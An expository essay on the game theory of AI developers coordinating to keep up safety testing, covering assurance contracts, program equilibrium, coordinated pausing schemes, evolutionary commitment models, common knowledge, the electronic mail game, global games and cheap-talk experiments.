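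A may not know its rival's payoffs. Let *r* be the probability that the rival has the payoffs in the standing example and would follow A's lead. Testing first is worth 4*r* to A and cutting first is worth 2, so A should test first if *r* is above 1/2. This threshold is lower than the 2/3 A needs when both choose at once, because A can no longer get 3 by cutting while its rival tests. But the rival must see A's tests before choosing, and A must not be able to abandon them quietly afterwards.

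Small steps reduce what the first mover risks. Suppose A and B divide their tests into ten parts and take turns, each checking that the other has finished a part before starting the next. If the loss from testing alone grows in proportion to the work done, A risks about 0.2 at a time instead of 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss the general idea as "disarmament". Players take turns verifiably giving up options, and each does so because it will induce the others to continue.

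The developers have to schedule the steps so that neither gains by stopping partway. This isn't always possible, and determining whether it is can take an impractical amount of computation. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a simple schedule with a known last step fails because whoever has the last step gains by skipping it, and the other can predict this. The steps also help only if each developer learns quickly whether the other has taken its turn.

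### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. If the others build the dike, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. If they don't, he loses 100 by helping and gets 0 by staying home. Every resident is better off staying home in both cases, so no one helps.

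The mayor could announce that work will start only if enough people turn up. This removes the risk of losing 100, but a resident who expects the others to build still gets 50 more by staying home. If the mayor instead announces that work will start only if everyone agrees to help, residents can no longer free-ride, because one refusal means no dike. A resident whose neighbors have all agreed then gets 900 by agreeing and 0 by refusing.

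Two developers could likewise sign a contract to test that takes effect only when both have signed. In the standing example, a developer that signs alone has no duty to test, so it cuts and gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by testing alone. If both sign, each gains 2, so signing is worth a cost of 0.1 in lawyers' time as long as the rival is more than 5% likely to sign. With five developers, all of whom must sign, each has to be about 47% sure that each rival will sign, if it treats their choices as independent. Without the contract, it would have to be more than 90% sure that each rival will test.

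There is still an equilibrium in which nobody signs. Tabarrok notes that if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, someone who expects the others not to agree has a reason to stay home. The others can reason the same way, which makes the pessimistic belief self-fulfilling. Requiring every signature also lets a single holdout block the agreement. But in the dilemma version, if the contract could start with four signatures out of five, each developer would want to be the one that didn't sign.

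Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes the pessimistic equilibrium by compensating signers if too few people sign. An entrepreneur offers the same contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, the entrepreneur pays each accepter *F*. If *K* or more accept, each accepter pays *S*, and the entrepreneur supplies a public good worth *V* to each of the *N* people.

Suppose *K* equals *N*, so that the contract fails if anyone refuses, and *S* is less than *V*. If someone else refuses, a person gets *F* by accepting and nothing by refusing. If everyone else accepts, the person gets *V* − *S* by accepting and nothing by refusing. Accepting is therefore the best choice whatever one believes about the others, so everyone should accept and the entrepreneur never has to pay *F*. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), people each pay $80 for a good worth $100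 to them, so each gains $20 if the contract succeeds.

A foundation could make the same kind of offer to developers by promising 0.2 to each one that signed a testing contract, payable only if another developer refused. Signing costs 0.1 in the running example, so a developer would gain by signing even if it was sure the contract would fail. If every developer signed, the foundation would owe nothing.

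In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok writes that refund bonuses worked in experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. The mechanism is weaker when the sponsor doesn't know how much each person values the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, with a large group and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that this uncertainty prevents such contracts from raising much money under most realistic conditions. In the developers' case, a single firm that would rather race than test jointly could refuse, and the foundation would then owe money to all the others.

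A bonus for signing does not make signatories keep their word. Tabarrok assumes that people who accept the contract will pay if it succeeds. If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, they would still need a court to enforce the commitment or enough expected future dealings with each other to make keeping it worthwhile.

### Strategies that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate. A player who switches to any other program will face defection, and gets at most 2 instead of 4 in the dilemma version. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game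 is played only once. The programs avoid circularity by comparing texts instead of predicting each other's choices.

This equilibrium is fragile because both players must submit exactly the same text, and two companies are unlikely to have identical policies. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) instead study programs that look for proof. They also have human institutions in mind, since one company can read another's bylaws. One of their programs defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

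Two such programs cooperate if the limit on the length of proofs is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for the case without a limit. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of *P*, both programs would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. Anyone who reads the programs can prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. So there is a proof of *P*, and the programs find it and cooperate.

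The same theorem implies that two programs will both defect if each is written to cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If *P* is now the statement that both defect, the same steps lead to a proof of *P*, so both programs defect. Few people would guess from reading the rules that programs cooperate under the suspicious one but not under this more generous one.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, offers a simpler program, which he compares to cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. The simulations end because each simulated copy also has a 1% chance of cooperating outright. This takes about a hundred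 levels on average, and every program above that level copies the cooperation.

A developer could imitate these programs by publishing a policy of testing fully as long as every rival's published policy contains the same clause. Rivals could check this condition by reading each other's policies. But a company, unlike a program, can depart from its published text. Critch and colleagues cite work on players who are only partly transparent to each other, which is closer to the position of real institutions. That work's results assume common knowledge that the players are rational, which Critch and colleagues suspect is unrealistic for present-day institutions.

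### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme in which every developer stops certain work when any one of them finds a dangerous model. The scheme starts by testing the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models it has already released, and stops publishing related research.

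The other developers then learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work. During the pause, the developer of the failed model isolates it, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting above the level that triggered the pause. They don't specify what the thresholds should be or how similar another developer's model must be for the pause to apply to it.

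Because the trigger is a test result, the developers don't have to wait for one of them to pause first. But each still needs to expect that the others will respond to the trigger. The scheme also gives developers a reason to conceal failures, since a developer that reports one stops its own work. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make developers comply:

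| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Contractual penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | An agreement with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law, including fines | A regulator | The regulator |

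Voluntary pausing could hold in an assurance game if developers trusted each other enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, public pressure would have to outweigh the gain from continuing alone. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions of pausing to the voluntary one, because money, prestige or national interests may be stronger than public pressure. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) partly supports this doubt. In its model, press coverage can push self-interested developers toward safe products, but it fails if the reporting is unreliable, or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

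A pausing agreement resembles an assurance contract with a fine attached. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might choose to pay the fine and carry on, so they suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also doubt that developers would sign. As an alternative, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Contractual penalties ultimately depend on an arbitrator or a court, so an agreement with fines still relies partly on an enforcer.

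Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the best compromise between what would be good for society and what is feasible. One auditor tests all the participants' models by the same standard, tells everyone when a model fails, and gives permission to resume paused work. This suits an assurance game well because the developers in it lack reliable information about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other developers could at least use the auditor's findings to decide when to retaliate.

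Developers could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors, either to protect a lead or to catch up. Alaga and Schuett think transparent tests and whistleblower protection would make such misuse riskier for developers. They believe the law should eventually require developers to test and pause, although passing such a law takes time and regulators may be reluctant to enforce it. Legally required pauses also avoid much of the antitrust risk of agreements between competitors.

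### Voluntary commitments in an evolutionary model

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, ask whether safety agreements would spread if developers copied whatever worked for others. In their model, two developers race for about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. Each round, a safe developer gives up 1 unit of payoff and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The two also share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds. The faster developer takes the prize, and equally fast developers split it. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*.

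These numbers give a developer the following average payoffs per round:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 152.4(1 − *p*) | 77(1 − *p*) |

If *p* is below about 34%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Between 34% and about 78%, both would be better off if both were safe, but a population that imitates success mostly ends up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. From 34% to about 66%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, they are in an assurance game, but being unsafe is risk-dominant until *p* reaches 78%.

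Han and colleagues then allow the two developers to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, as in an assurance contract. Developers can follow one of five strategies:

- commit, act safely if the other commits too, and punish a partner that cheats
- commit and act safely in the same way, but never punish
- commit and cheat
- refuse to commit but act safely anyway
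- refuse to commit and act unsafely

If a rival refuses to commit, the two honest strategies that do commit act unsafely toward it. Punishment slows a cheater down. In peer punishment, the cheater's partner punishes it and loses some speed too, while in institutional punishment a third party punishes it and the partner loses no speed.

Suppose *p* is 50%. Two developers that commit and keep their word each get a payoff of 51. If one of them instead meets a rival that refuses to commit and acts unsafely, both act unsafely and get 38.5 each, so refusing brings no advantage over honest developers. But a developer that commits and then cheats gets 76.2 if its partner never punishes, and the partner gets 0.6. The conditional commitment therefore protects safe developers from rivals that openly refuse, but punishment is needed to deal with those that cheat.

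In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe developers that refuse to commit are the most common type in the long run when risk is low. Developers that commit and punish are most common in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and at higher risks developers act safely without any commitment. Peer punishment works best when it cuts a cheater's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and slows the punisher by only 0.3. If it also slows the punisher by 1, some cheaters remain, but there is still less unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone than with punishment and no commitments. Institutional punishment gives similar results, but commitments increase safety less if it slows a cheater by only 0.5, which just cancels the cheater's speed advantage.

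In the model, a voluntary agreement can spread among selfish players if it takes effect only when both join and someone can punish cheats. The model is less useful for predicting how a few large firms would behave. It assumes 100 players who meet in pairs, copy successful strategies and occasionally try a random one. Five developers would have few others to copy, and a firm ruined by a disaster may not get to learn from it. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two parties to later work. It is also unclear how one company could slow a cheater down, though they suggest damaging its public reputation.

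The model also defines social welfare narrowly, since an unsafe developer loses its own earnings in a disaster but the public is unharmed. Han and colleagues conclude that punishing all unsafe behavior would be over-regulation when *p* is below about a third, but this might not be true if the disaster also hurt other people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most such models assume that the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems might coexist.

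People playing a related race game have not clearly behaved as evolutionary theory would suggest. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the theory with a human experiment by Domingos and Han. In the evolutionary model, the most common strategy is to copy the rival after the first move. That first move is unsafe when the maximum risk of losing everything is 60% and safe when it is 90%. The experiment's planned comparison found no clear difference in how players behaved at the two risk levels.

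## What must developers know about each other's intentions?

A developer that has promised to test if its rival tests still has to predict what the rival will do. It may be unsure of the rival's preferences, because the rival could either have the payoffs of the standing example (call such a developer willing) or gain 5 by cutting alone. It may be unsure of the rival's plan, since even a willing developer may plan to cut. And it may be unsure what the rival believes about other developers, including the one making the prediction.

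Knowing a willing developer's preferences isn't enough to predict its plan, because the plan also depends on its beliefs. Suppose both developers are willing and each knows that the other is, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B believes A is unwilling. If B did believe that, it would expect A to cut and would cut too, so A's probability that B will test is at most 60%. That is below the threshold belief of 2/3, so A cuts. If B suspects that A has this doubt, B cuts as well, even though neither has misjudged the other's preferences.

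Telling A that B knows A is willing to cooperate would remove A's doubt about what B knows, but it may leave B uncertain. If B hasn't heard that A was told, B would still suspect that A has this doubt, and A might suspect that B suspects it.

### Mutual and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a fact as mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it. Common knowledge requires more than this. The students in a class may all know that their instructor will be late, while each thinks that no other student knows. If one of them tells the whole class that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge.

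*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a well-known puzzle to show that saying aloud what everyone knows can change what people are able to work out. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. Since he said no, she must be muddy, and Bob concludes the same about himself. Without the announcement, Alice couldn't reason this way, because for all she knew, Bob saw no mud and didn't know that anyone was muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

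The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). Nobody can think through an endless chain of thoughts about what others know, so Lewis derived the chain from a public event, such as an announcement. The event must give everyone reason to believe the fact in question and to believe that everyone else has noticed the event. People must also know that they share the same background information and ways of reasoning. Each step of the chain then follows, whether or not anyone thinks it through. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people believe in this way may be false.

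The economist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition of common knowledge in 1976. It uses chains of possible states of the world that start from the actual state, where each state is one that at least one of the people can't tell apart from the state before it. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every state on every such chain. In the earlier example, A can't tell the actual state apart from one in which B doesn't know that A is willing. In that second state, B can't rule out a third in which A is unwilling. A's willingness is therefore not common knowledge, although both developers know of it.

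Even if both developers' willingness became common knowledge, that wouldn't settle what they plan to do, because both testing and both cutting are equilibria of the standing example. To follow what Lewis calls a convention, people need common knowledge of the game, of each other's rationality, and of their intention to follow one particular equilibrium.

Who talks to whom also matters. The political scientist Michael Chwe found this in a model of revolts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose, similarly, that four developers will each test only if certain that at least two others will. They talk privately in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. All four are willing, and A knows that B and D are, which would be enough. But A doesn't know whether C is willing. If C were unwilling, B would know of only one willing partner, A, and would cut. A therefore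 can't be certain that B will test, or that D will, for the same reason, so A cuts. The other three are in the same position and cut too.

Suppose instead that A, B and C all talk to each other, while D talks only to C. There are still four conversations, but A, B and C now have common knowledge that all three are willing, and they can all test. Chwe assumes that when there are several equilibria, people choose the one with the most participation. So a round of private assurances between pairs of chief executives may achieve less than one meeting of three.

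### The coordinated attack problem

Developers that can't meet might try to create common knowledge by exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses examine this possibility using a problem that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

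Suppose General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without the confirmation. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and then he doesn't know whether B received that message. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but however many messages arrive, the generals need one more level.

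Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after five deliveries. Whoever sent the fifth message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general would have to attack even if the fifth message went missing. Four deliveries would then be enough, and by the same argument so would three, and eventually none. But with no messages, B hasn't heard of the attack. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general theorem that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without them.

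The generals' problem is harder than the developers' in two ways. First, the generals must attack at the same moment, while developers can start testing a few days apart. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge for people who need only act within a fixed time of each other, which can be attained in many practical cases. Second, the generals insist on certainty, whereas a developer in the standing example needs a probability of only 2/3.

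### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that doubts about messages can still prevent cooperation between players who are willing to take a risk. In the paper, two players are in one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. The argument also applies to developers if we change the payoffs and probabilities.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new danger has appeared. If it has, both developers have the payoffs of the standing example. If it hasn't, they have the payoffs of the dilemma version, and both cut. Only A can detect the danger. When A detects it, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. The developers then reason as follows.

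1. B receives nothing. Either there is no danger (probability 0.5), or there is and A's message got lost (0.05). B is about 91% sure that there is no danger and that A will cut, so B cuts.
2. A sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either the message got lost (0.1), or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is a 53% chance that B received nothing, in which case B cuts. Even if B would test in the other case, A's probability that B tests is only 47%, so A cuts.
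3. B receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that B's confirmation got lost. A would then be in the position of step 2 and would cut, so B cuts.

The same calculation applies at every later step, so both developers cut no matter how many messages arrive. They do this even though, when there is a danger, both know about it 90% of the time and an average of nine messages get through before one is lost. More reliable computers would not help, because a developer waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was.

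The argument works because the threshold belief is above 50%, which means that cutting is risk-dominant. If the threshold were 40%, a probability of 47% would be enough for A, and the developers could test as soon as the first message arrived.

Whether developers can coordinate also depends on how information reaches them. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding choice if messages rarely fail. Suppose a mediator who detects the danger writes to both developers, and each letter has a 10% chance of getting lost. A developer that receives its letter is 90% sure that the other did too, so both can test. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem persists when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

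Rubinstein thought his result contradicted common sense, since most people would surely act after, say, 17 messages. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, which he thinks is generally false of real people. If A thinks it more than 2/3 likely that B is a simpler reasoner who tests as soon as it hears of the danger, then one confirmation is enough for A to test, even if A is wrong about B. Lederman's point makes it doubtful that companies would fail to cooperate just because their last email went unanswered. But it solves the problem only if developers expect each other to be this trusting, and a developer may well expect a rival's lawyers and strategists to be suspicious.

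### Common *p*-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker requirement than common knowledge, called common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least *p*, gives a probability of at least *p* to the others doing the same, and so on without end, as with common knowledge.

In the standing example, common 2/3-belief that both developers are willing is enough to support joint testing. Suppose each developer follows the rule "test if I think it at least 2/3 likely that our willingness is common 2/3-belief". When their willingness really is common 2/3-belief, A gives a probability of at least 2/3 to its being so. If it is so, B is following the same rule and tests. A's probability that B will test is therefore at least 2/3, and A can do no better than test. The same is true of B. (The rule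 never asks an unwilling developer to test, because a developer that knows it is unwilling can't think it 2/3 likely that both are willing.)

A single event can meet this requirement, even though the chain of beliefs is as endless as it is for common knowledge. Suppose two chief executives meet to discuss testing, and the meeting counts as a success if both companies are willing and both executives come away trusting the other. Suppose also that whenever a meeting succeeds, each executive is 80% sure that it did. After a successful meeting, A is 80% sure of the success, and therefore at least 80% sure that B is 80% sure of it, and so on. A's confidence that B is sure doesn't fall to 64% (80% of 80%), because all the doubts are about the same event. A expects a payoff of 3.2 from testing and 2.8 from cutting, so A tests, and so does B.

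Common *p*-belief also explains what goes wrong in the electronic mail game. The danger never becomes common 2/3-belief, because whoever is waiting for a reply is only 47% sure that its last message arrived. Monderer and Samet found that the players can do better if nobody sends replies. In the developers' version, A would then send one message and be 90% sure that B had received it. B would know about the danger and would know that A knew. Both could test, although A could never find out whether B had heard. Automatic replies leave the players less sure of what the other knows when they have to decide, because a missing reply makes the sender doubt that its message arrived.

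Common *p*-belief does not guarantee cooperation, because joint cutting is still an equilibrium. The developers must also expect each other to choose testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cédric Paternotte finds that common *p*-belief captures what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge but becomes less robust as the group grows. With five developers, for example, each must be at least 2/3 sure that all four rivals left the same meeting convinced.

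### Global games

Small doubts can also come from perception. Lederman argues that people don't have common knowledge even of things in plain view. In one example, Alice and Bob look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Neither can judge heights exactly, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice. Lederman repeats this step and concludes that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The philosopher Immerman objects that the chain often breaks, for instance if both know that no mast is between 100 and 300 cm tall.

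Developers may judge their payoffs slightly differently. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) define a global game as one in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. They show that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink toward zero.

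To see why, suppose that cutting testing does *h* more harm to a developer than the standing example assumes. The payoff from testing is still 4 if the rival tests and 0 if it doesn't, while the payoff from cutting is 3 − *h* if the rival tests and 2 − *h* if it doesn't. If *h* is above 2, a developer tests whatever it expects its rival to do. If *h* is below −1, meaning that cutting does less harm than the standing example assumes, it cuts testing whatever it expects. Values between −1 and 2 give assurance games.

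A developer that estimates *h* at just under 2 knows that its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be above 2, in which case the rival tests. With an even chance that the rival tests, the expected payoff is 2 from testing and about 0.5 from cutting, so the developer tests. Developers with slightly lower estimates can work this out, which makes them confident enough to test too, and the same reasoning then applies to still lower estimates. At each stage, the developer on the borderline gives its rival an even chance of testing, so it compares 2 from testing with 2.5 − *h* from cutting. The process stops at *h* = 0.5, where the two payoffs are equal. The same reasoning also stops at 0.5 when it starts with developers that cut because they estimate *h* below −1 and works upward.

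Developers test if they estimate *h* above 0.5 and cut if they estimate it below. In the standing example they cut, since 2.5 is more than 2, even though both are almost certain that joint testing is an equilibrium and that both would prefer it. The argument also implies that a modest change in payoffs could change what both developers do. A liability rule that reduced the payoff from cutting by slightly more than 0.5 would lead both to test, although the reduction would have to exceed 2 to make testing best for a developer that was sure its rival would cut.

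One objection is that developers also have public information. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2007) reviews criticism that the result depends on how precise private information is compared with public information. Public information such as market prices can help players coordinate, which restores both equilibria. If two developers rely mainly on the same published report about a dangerous model, each can predict the other's estimate quite well and has no reason to think the other is equally likely to test or cut. They may then both test, but they may also both cut, because the report doesn't determine which equilibrium they expect. Morris and Shin also ask what the private signals correspond to in real life, which is hard to answer for AI developers too.

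People are also unlikely to reason through so many steps. If the developers' estimates of *h* never differ by more than 0.01, each step can lower the borderline by at most 0.01, so getting from 2 to 0.5 takes at least 150 steps, and smaller differences require even more. But people may reach the same choice by a shorter route, for example by assuming that a rival they know little about is equally likely to cut or not. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* says that the approach has strong experimental support, which would be surprising if it depended on people reasoning through 150 steps. Cutting is therefore a plausible prediction in the standing example when developers share little information about each other, but a less convincing one once they have good public evidence about each other's plans.

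### The intentions of a company

All these models treat a developer as a single person, but a company's executives, board, investors and staff may want different things, and the staff who run the tests largely determine how thorough they are. For a rival's purposes, a company intends to test if the people who can order, fund, carry out or stop the tests will together ensure that they happen. A chief executive's sincere plan to test is good evidence of this, but the company may not follow it.

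Suppose a rival is 90% sure that each of four groups will support testing: the executives, the board, the main investors and the testing staff. If any group could stop the tests and the groups decide independently, the rival should be only about 66% sure that the company will test, which is just under the threshold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for some companies, because the groups influence each other and can prevent each other from cutting the tests. For example, staff who refuse to release an untested model might keep a company to its plan after its executives change their minds. The estimate could also be too optimistic, since all four groups may change their minds for the same reason, such as a shortage of money.

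Common belief is harder to establish between companies than between two people. After two chief executives meet, each still has to persuade colleagues who weren't there to trust the other company, and each has to guess how well the other has succeeded. If one of them leaves, the successor may know about the meeting only from a memo. The company's plan may be unchanged, but its rival can no longer assume that the new chief executive trusts it.

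Knowledge of a rival's intentions also goes out of date. A company's preferences may change when a new market makes it more profitable to cut alone. Its plan can change in one board meeting, and its beliefs about competitors may change whenever it hears a rumor. Suppose A is 90% sure today that B will test, and each month there is a 5% chance that B abandons its plan without A finding out. A's confidence falls to about 70% after five months and 66% after six, at which point A cuts, even if B has kept to its plan. If B expects A to lose confidence sooner than this, B will cut sooner too.

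If A received new, equally good evidence every three months, such as from an inspection, its confidence would never fall below 77%. But B's chance of changing course probably varies from month to month. B is most tempted to cut testing when it has fallen behind or is about to release a model, so evidence from a quiet month may be of little use by the time of the release. B also has the most reason to conceal a change of plan just before a release, when A most needs to know about it.

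## Can announcements and costly acts create that knowledge?

The easiest way for a developer to inform its rivals of its plans is to announce them. Economists call an announcement cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and can't be checked. A developer can say "I will test" and then cut the tests, but its rivals may still have reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk affects what listeners do, so a speaker who misleads a listener can suffer from the listener's mistake.

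### When is "I will test" believable?

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to do what it said it would. "I will test" is self-committing in the standing example but not in the dilemma version, where a developer would rather cut testing even if its rival believed the message.

A stricter requirement is that the message be self-signaling, meaning the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises to cooperate in a stag hunt can fail it. In the standing example, a developer that plans to cut gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival cuts. It wants its rival to test, so it announces that it will test, as an honest developer would. Aumann concluded that the announcement reveals only what the speaker wants the listener to do, which the listener already knew.

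Aumann's objection depends on cutting alone having a higher payoff (3) than both developers cutting (2). If the payoff from cutting alone were also 2, a developer that planned to cut wouldn't care what its rival did and would have no reason to lie. If it were only 1, perhaps because the public put all the blame on that developer, a developer that planned to cut would want its rival to cut too and would gain by admitting its plan. Reducing the payoff from cutting alone therefore makes announcements more believable and lowers the threshold belief.

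Farrell had argued in 1988 that the order of events matters. If a developer has already decided to cut before it speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling. If it speaks before deciding, it is less clear that the objection holds, because a developer that expects to be believed does best by keeping its word. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. They can't prove it, because there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores announcements and speakers therefore have no reason to make truthful ones. But they think people who share a language rarely treat each other's words as meaningless.

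An announcement can be useful even if many developers would lie. Suppose B is 60% sure that A will test, but would need to be more than 2/3 sure to test as well. If every developer says "I will test" whatever it plans, B stays at 60%. But if all developers that plan to test say so, and fewer than three in four of those that plan to cut would lie, hearing the announcement raises B's confidence above 2/3. So we need to know how often people lie in games like this, and how often others believe them.

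### What people do after announcing a plan

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had pairs of people choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 800 points whatever the other person did. The risky one paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, so it was worth choosing only if a player was at least 80% sure the other would choose it too. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, as reported in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, both players took the risk 0% of the time when neither could announce a plan, 53% when one could, and 90% when both could. But these players had little reason to lie, because a player who chose the safe option gained nothing by misleading the other.

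In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton gave players such a reason. Their experiment, published in a journal in 2001, involved 160 people at the University of Manchester. Some played the game Cooper and colleagues had used, while others played a version in which the safe option paid 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 if not, so everyone wanted the other player to take the risk. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. In half of the sessions, both players announced their intended choice by computer before each round.

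| | Safe player has no reason to lie | Safe player has a reason to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both took the risk after both had announced it | 93% | 25% |

Players in both games announced the risky choice more than 80% of the time, but in the second game they often went on to make the safe one. Even after both players in that game had announced the risky choice, each made it only about half the time, short of the 87.5% likelihood needed for the other player to do better by choosing it too. Given how people behaved, the most profitable plan was to promise the risky choice and then make the safe one. These results strongly support Aumann's argument.

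Charness found nearly the opposite with 252 participants in Barcelona, mostly students. In his games too, a player who planned to choose the safe option wanted the other to take the risk. The threshold belief ranged from 2/3, as in the standing example, to 7/8. One player in each pair could mark a choice on a slip that read "I intend to play", and the other player then received the slip. Both players took the risk 86% of the time with these messages and 16% without them. After a message announcing the risky choice, senders and receivers each made that choice 94% of the time.

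Charness also tested Farrell's point about order. When everyone knew that the senders had made their choices before writing, both players took the risk only 38% of the time. In two of the six groups nearly everyone took the risk, but in two others nearly everyone soon stopped doing so. The importance of order is a problem for developers, because a rival usually can't see whether a company decided before it spoke. A chief executive might promise full testing after approving a schedule that leaves no time for it.

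It's not clear why the two experiments disagree. When Charness used the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' second game, both players still took the risk 84% of the time. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust a written message more than one sent by computer, or that participants in the two experiments had different beliefs about each other. If beliefs explain the difference, a developer's announcement could succeed or fail depending on whether other developers tend to believe such announcements.

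Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with written messages, in which 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate. Only about one in ten of them did, and both players cooperated in 2% of cases, so writing a message by hand doesn't by itself make people honest. Announcements are therefore likely to help developers only if they are in an assurance game, or believe they are.

Honest announcements can also lead people to the worse equilibrium. In a third game by Clark and colleagues, players who chose the safe option did better if the other player chose it too, so nobody had a reason to mislead. Players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risk and 900 each if both played safe. Only about half of the announcements were for the risky option, and most players used the announcements to settle on the safe one. Clark and colleagues suspect the extra 100 points weren't enough to tempt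 them. Two developers that expect joint cutting to be nearly as profitable as cooperation might also use their statements to reassure each other that neither will do more than the minimum.

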